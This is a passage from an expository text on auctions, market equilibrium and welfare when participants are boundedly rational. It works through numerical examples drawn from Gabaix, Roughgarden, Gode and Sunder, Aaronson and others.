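- If he doesn't know his value, he bids $50. If Nadia finds out hers, she wins at $50 whenever the object is worth $100 to her, so the information is worth $25 on average.
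- If he knows his value, he bids $0 or $100. Nadia gains $25 on average whether or not she knows her own value, so the information is worth nothing.

She therefore has no dominant strategy, even though honest bidding is best once she has decided what to learn. In one equilibrium, one bidder finds out and the other doesn't, and the seller earns $25 on average. If finding out costs more than $25, neither bidder does, both bid $50, and the seller earns $50. The proof of revenue equivalence assumes that the distribution of bidders' information is fixed, but here it depends partly on the auction's rules.

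David Thompson and Kevin Leyton-Brown proved in 2011 that, when bidders have independent private values and must pay to learn them, the only single-object auctions with dominant strategies are sequential posted prices, in which the seller makes each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn. Suppose the object is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100 to Nadia, and she can pay $15 to find out which. If her price is $60, buying without finding out would lose her $10 on average. Finding out first would gain her $40 half the time, or $5 on average after the $15 cost, so it is her best choice whatever her rival knows.

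### Choosing a format

A seller who can't rely on revenue equivalence should estimate how the likely bidders will behave under each format, and how much she would lose if the estimate were wrong. With two first-time bidders, uniform values and a minimum price of $50, a second-price auction earns $41.7 if they bid their true values. A first-price auction with level-1 bidders earns $47.9 if their beliefs shift with the minimum price and $37.5 if they don't. If the seller is certain that both bidders are at level 1, the first-price auction is better only if she thinks the chance of a shift is above 40%.

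Crawford notes that a first-price auction can earn more than a second-price auction when most bidders are at level 1. As in bilateral trade, this advantage fades with experience, and both formats earn $41.7 once bidders play equilibrium. The advantage therefore matters more to a seller with one valuable object than to one who holds many auctions with the same bidders. A second-price auction or ascending clock is safer when the seller knows little about how the bidders think, provided the bidders know their own values.

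When the bidders are learning programs, the seller should first consider what feedback they receive. A first-price auction that reveals the lowest bid that would have won performs well in both the no-regret and the Q-learning studies of a single object. If she has to use a second-price auction, a minimum price limits her loss of revenue. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, a minimum of $40 guarantees her at least that much whenever the stronger program buys, while without a minimum she receives $27 on average.

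A seller can use language models to run trial auctions cheaply, but she should judge the results by the models' bids, not their written plans. Zhu and colleagues found that prompts that improved the bids did not equally improve the strategic understanding expressed in the plans, and that other prompts changed the plans without improving the bids. When working out a value takes a lot of effort, posted prices spare bidders from guessing what their rivals have learned, but the seller has to choose the prices well.

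## Markets and welfare with bounded participants

The first welfare theorem concerns a whole economy rather than a single sale. Its proof, outlined in the first section, uses consumers' choices to show that anyone who would gain from a different allocation can't afford her new bundle, and that everyone else's new bundle costs at least as much as what they own. Both claims assume that each consumer has found the best bundle she can afford at the true prices. The rest of the proof is arithmetic and holds however people choose.

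### Consumers who misread prices

Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, studies consumers who pay only partial attention to prices. If a good usually costs d and now costs p, the consumer acts as if it cost

d + m(p − d),

where m, her attention to that price, lies between 0 and 1. She pays more attention to prices that vary a lot and to goods that take up much of her budget. If her basket turns out to be too expensive at the till, she puts things back until she can pay for it.

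Suppose Ines and Otto trade cheese and bread. Each ranks bundles by multiplying the two quantities, so an attentive consumer spends half her money on each good. Cheese costs $2 a kilo and bread $1. Ines knows this, but Otto acts as if cheese cost its usual $1, so he wants equal amounts of both.

| | Owns | Buys | After a further swap | Cost of the last bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ines** | 1 kg cheese, 6 kg bread | 2 kg cheese, 4 kg bread | 2.4 kg cheese, 3.4 kg bread | $8.20 |
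| **Otto** | 3 kg cheese | 2 kg cheese, 2 kg bread | 1.6 kg cheese, 2.6 kg bread | $5.80 |

Supply equals demand, so this is an equilibrium, but it isn't efficient. If Otto now gives Ines 0.4 kg of cheese for 0.6 kg of bread, her product rises from 8 to 8.16 and his from 4 to 4.16. The proof fails because Otto had $6 and could have afforded the better bundle.

Gabaix proves that an equilibrium is efficient if and only if everyone perceives the same relative prices, even if those perceptions are wrong. If Ines and Otto both thought cheese cost $1.50 when it cost $2, each would hold 1.5 kg of bread per kilo of cheese, and no swap could help both. But Otto, who sells cheese, would end up with 14% more of each good than in the equilibrium where both are attentive and cheese costs $1.50.

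The waste in the original example is small, since a planner could leave both people as well off as they are with 1.4% less of each good. If Otto noticed half of any change from the usual price, cheese would cost about $1.63 and the waste would fall to 0.14%. Gabaix shows more generally that losses near the usual price grow with the square of the error. But the errors can be large. He cites a 2009 study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft that estimated shoppers' attention to sales taxes at 0.35.

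Even this waste may not be worth removing, since Otto would have to put effort into watching prices. If the planner must count that effort as a loss, the welfare theorem can hold again, as long as one person's choices don't make it harder for others to follow prices.

### Finding the prices

The theorem takes equilibrium prices as given, but some person or process has to find them. Computer scientists often study Fisher markets, in which buyers start with fixed budgets and no goods. If each extra kilo of a good always adds the same utility, a fast algorithm can find the prices.

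Now suppose that a buyer's first kilo of bread is worth more to her than later ones. She can still easily decide what to buy, by choosing whatever adds the most utility per dollar until her money runs out. But finding the equilibrium prices becomes PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2009) proved this for markets where people trade what they own. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem stays PPAD-complete even if demand for each good only has to be within 9% of supply.

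The proof builds a logic circuit out of buyers, with a high price standing for 1 and a low price for 0. For example, a buyer might first buy a fixed amount of one good and spend the rest of their money on another. The more the first good costs, the less the buyer has left for the second, which tends to lower the second good's price. Prices that clear this market give a consistent set of values for all the wires in the circuit.

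Bounded buyers might accept bundles that are less than optimal, which can make the problem easier. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, report that it becomes easy if each buyer will settle for half the utility she could get. They also proved that it remains PPAD-hard if buyers accept only some small fixed shortfall from their best utility, assuming the PCP for PPAD conjecture.

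These results concern the hardest markets. Fast algorithms for finding an equilibrium exist when there are only a few goods, or when the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for the others. In other markets, an economist who relies on the welfare theorem needs some reason to believe that prices have reached equilibrium.

### Traders who bid at random

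Some markets come close to efficiency even when the traders do almost no reasoning. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a laboratory double auction with programs that made random bids and offers. The one restriction was that a buyer's program never bid more than the good was worth to the buyer, and a seller's program never asked less than the seller's cost. The programs captured "close to 100 percent" of the possible gains from trade.

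A smaller market shows why the restriction matters. Two buyers value a good at $100 and $60, and two sellers have costs of $20 and $80. The total gain is largest, at $80, when only the $100 buyer and the $20 seller trade. Suppose buyers and sellers meet in random pairs. Each buyer bids a random amount between $0 and her value, each seller asks a random amount between his cost and $100, and a pair trades if the bid is at least the ask.

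The first trade is the best one 60% of the time, and it leaves no other worthwhile trade. Otherwise the traders make two trades, for a total gain of $60. The average gain is $72, or 90% of the maximum. If the traders could also bid above their values and ask below their costs, everyone would eventually trade, and the total gain would always be $60, or 75% of the maximum.

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. A later paper, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, replicates their results but finds that they depend crucially on a detail of the market rules that earlier researchers had overlooked. Such details can matter a lot. In the small market, for example, the $100 buyer and the $20 seller are sure to trade eventually if they keep meeting, but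 they trade only 40% of the time if each can make just one offer.

To avoid trading at a loss, the random buyers must also know what the good is worth to them. Bounded reasoners may not know this. Nora, for example, couldn't work out what her lottery ticket was worth to her. More intelligent traders also don't always make a market more efficient. In the simulated double auctions of *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency*, smart traders could reduce efficiency, much as Erika and Peter lose worthwhile trades by holding out for better prices.

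When people trade several goods, they can reach an efficient allocation by recognising improvements, without having to find their optimal bundles. In 1975, Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter proved that random proposals lead to a Pareto efficient allocation if people can keep trading, accept only changes that don't harm them, and their trades don't affect anyone else. Ines and Otto could therefore eliminate their remaining waste by meeting after the market closes and proposing random swaps. This may take a long time, though, and it doesn't determine how they share the gains.

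### Welfare guarantees without equilibrium

The price of anarchy measures how inefficient self-interested play can be. In games where players minimize costs, it is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A bound on this ratio is of little use if the players never reach equilibrium. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2015) identified a kind of proof whose bounds can still apply in that case.

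Let C(s) be the total cost of outcome s, and let Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) be player i's cost if she alone switches from s to her part in another outcome s\*. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with μ below 1, if for every s and s\*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s).

If s is an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, so C(s) is at most the left-hand side. Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s\*).

Take three drivers and six roads, where driving along a road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it. Each driver has two routes.

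| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A3, A1, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If everyone takes the short route, each trip lasts 2 minutes and the total is 6. If everyone takes the long route, each A road has two cars and each B road has one, so each trip lasts 5 minutes and the total is 15. The second outcome is still an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to her short route would share the A road with two other cars and the B road with one, and her trip would again take 5 minutes.

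Smoothness shows that no equilibrium of such a game, with any number of drivers and roads, can be worse than this ratio of 15 to 6. Suppose a road carries y cars in the best outcome and z in the equilibrium. If the drivers consider switching to their best-outcome routes one at a time, y of them consider this road, and each would find at most z + 1 cars on it. Their delays there add up to at most y(z + 1). For whole numbers,

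y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The total delay on a road with y cars is y², so summing over all roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

The proof uses equilibrium only once, to show that no driver gains by switching to one fixed route. No-regret learners satisfy the same condition on average, and the smoothness inequality holds in every round, whichever routes the drivers choose. Their average total delay is therefore at most 5/2 times the best possible, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as their regret does. If each of the three drivers still has a regret of 0.1 minutes per round, the bound rises from 15 to 15.45 minutes. Roughgarden also covers players who only roughly optimise. If no driver can cut her delay by more than about a tenth by switching, total delay is at most about 2.9 times the best possible.

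Bounds proved in other ways may not carry over. Suppose four drivers each choose one of six parallel roads, and a trip takes one minute for each driver on the road. In an equilibrium without randomisation, each driver has a road to herself and takes 1 minute. It is also an equilibrium for all four to choose at random, but then each takes 1.5 minutes on average, which is 1.5 times as long. For parallel roads whose delays rise linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy without randomisation is only 4/3, so the 4/3 bound fails for mixed equilibria and for learners.

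A similar argument works for first-price auctions. Let v be the largest value any bidder has for the object, and let p be the winning bid. The bidder with value v could have bid v/2. If that bid had won, she would have gained v/2. If it had lost, she would have gained nothing, but someone else must have bid at least v/2, so v/2 − p is at most zero. Either way, she would have gained at least v/2 − p. In equilibrium she earns at least that much on average, and the other bidders don't lose on average, so adding the seller's revenue p gives an average total of at least v/2.

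A first-price auction therefore achieves at least half of the greatest possible total value in equilibrium, and also in the long run when the bidders are no-regret learners with fixed values. Replacing the bid v/2 with a random bid b, drawn with density 1/(v − b) between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The guarantee covers the total value but not the seller's share, which can still be low, as in the bidding cycle from the previous section.

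Roughgarden reports a guarantee of half the maximum possible welfare when many goods are sold in separate, simultaneous second-price auctions. The guarantee requires that an extra good is worth less to a bidder the more goods she has, and that she never bids more for a set of goods than it is worth to her. A Clarke-Groves mechanism would achieve full efficiency, but the designer might never finish computing the allocation.

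### Agreeing and refusing to trade

The trades so far happen because people value goods differently. Differences in information alone shouldn't lead to trade. In 1976, Aumann proved that two people with the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that large disagreements remain impossible when common knowledge is only approximate. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied Aumann's reasoning to markets in 1982. If Bob offers Alice shares only because of something he has learned, his offer is evidence that they are worth less than the price, so she should refuse.

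Bounded reasoning gives people another reason to trade. Nora would sell ticket B for $10 to someone who has checked which squares leave a remainder of 1, even though they both know the same facts about the draw. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, because no probability distribution over consistent states gives Nora's valuation. She could still protect herself by asking why anyone would want to buy the ticket.

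Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked whether agreement might take too long. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. After about 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1 this is about 1,000 messages, however much each of them knows.

The proof uses an imaginary eavesdropper who hears every message and knows nothing else. Whenever Alice's and Bob's estimates have at least a δ chance of differing by more than ε, the next messages raise the average square of the eavesdropper's estimate by at least about δε². That average can't exceed 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

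Interpreting messages is harder than exchanging them, because Alice has to consider what Bob might know, what he thinks she might know, and so on back through the conversation. Aaronson designed a procedure that does this by random sampling, with noise added to the messages so that small errors don't matter. Its running time doesn't depend on how much the two people know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 1/2, it calls its sampling and evaluation routines more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ times. Aaronson expected large improvements and concluded that complexity isn't a major barrier to agreement. His result on messages supports that conclusion much better than his result on computation does.

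*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the nested reasoning by assuming neither perfect Bayesian rationality nor a common prior. Suppose a doctor and a prediction model exchange predictions about a new patient each day. Each must meet a limited calibration condition. For example, on days when the model has just predicted 60% and the doctor replies 40%, the predicted event must happen 40% of the time. The doctor's average squared error on those days is then lower than the model's by 0.2² = 0.04. Squared error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements can't continue for many rounds.

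This gives the same 1/(δε²) limit as Aaronson's, but the limit now holds on all but a share δ of days. An efficient procedure can make any prediction model meet the condition. If the two need to agree only on what to do, such as which treatment to give, the limit falls to 1/(δε), which is 100 rounds instead of 1,000 in the example above.

People can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a different one of two fair coins and want to know whether the coins match. Both immediately say 50%, though together they could be certain. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) rules out such cases by assuming that whenever the parties' combined information would improve a prediction, at least one party's information alone would improve it somewhat. These protocols also assume that both parties report their estimates honestly or at least meet the calibration condition. A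 trader with something to sell may have reasons not to.

Li and Deng (2025) argue in *Will AI Trade?* that computational limits can reverse the no-trade result. In their version of matching pennies, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and each player commits to a series of moves that repeats forever. The length of the repeating part represents her computing power, and Li and Deng first assume that she must use all of it.

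If both lengths are 100, one player wins at most half the time. She could win every round by choosing each of her 100 moves to beat the one it meets, so someone can always gain at least 1/2 by changing strategy. With lengths of 100 and 101, each of Rowena's moves meets each of Colin's equally often and timing no longer helps, so two series that each mix the moves nearly evenly are almost an equilibrium. Li and Deng prove that, as computing power grows, players with almost equal power can approach equilibrium in every two-player finite game if and only if their lengths always differ from some point on. If players may also use shorter series, someone in matching pennies can always gain at least 1/3.

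Li and Deng's mathematics doesn't support their warning that markets could stop trading when AI agents have slightly different computing power. They define "trade" as a failure to reach Nash equilibrium, but nobody in their model owns anything, exchanges anything or has private information. Erika and Peter, by contrast, trade in equilibrium. Li and Deng's result is closer to Halpern and Pass's finding that small computational costs can remove the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

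### Welfare when choices contain mistakes

We had to know Otto's preferences to call his purchases inefficient. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, but Otto's choices are misleading. He spends $4 of his $6 on cheese, so an observer who assumed that Otto knew the prices would conclude that he likes cheese more than bread.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a welfare standard that relies only on choices. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This relation can't contain a cycle, because if x were unambiguously chosen over y, y over z, and z over x, a person offered all three could choose none of them. They also show that any more discriminating standard would sometimes overrule people's choices.

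The main objection is that the standard often fails to rank the options when people make mistakes. Suppose Otto buys 1.5 kg of cheese and 3 kg of bread on days when a large sign shows the price of cheese, and 2 kg of each on other days. He can afford both bundles every day, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their standard is "not universally discerning" and allow for refinements. An analyst could ignore the days without a sign, but she would then be deciding which choices are mistakes. If nobody ever put up a sign, the standard would count Otto's mistaken choice of 2 kg of each as better for him.

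The alternative is to model the mistake explicitly. In Gabaix's model, Otto has ordinary preferences but a wrong idea of the price, so an economist can calculate what the error costs him. With full attention, he could be as well off with $5.66 as he is now with $6, so the error costs him 34 cents.

Gabaix also shows how to estimate attention from purchases. Suppose that when the price of cheese rises by 10 cents, and a shopper receives just enough money to compensate her, she buys 40 grams more bread. When the price of bread rises by 10 cents, with the same kind of compensation, she buys 80 grams more cheese. The two responses would be equal if she were fully attentive, so her attention to the price of cheese is half her attention to the price of bread. This method measures only relative attention, and it holds near the usual prices.

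The objection to this approach is that the analyst's model determines what counts as a mistake. An attentive person who preferred cheese would have bought what Otto did, and her loss would be zero. More data can separate the two cases, but only if the model is right about how people misperceive prices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues that recovering hidden objectives from inconsistent choices and measuring well-being directly both face serious conceptual difficulties.

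When people make mistakes in reasoning, an economist can sometimes get better evidence of what they want by showing them the calculation and letting them choose again. Nora revised her valuation when she learned that her two tickets paid on the same balls, and Otto changes his basket when he sees the sign. Their second choices are better evidence because they presumably wouldn't go back to the first ones. This test can't be used when nobody can do the calculation, such as finding the best of a very large number of combinations, and it is unreliable when the person explaining the calculation has something to sell.
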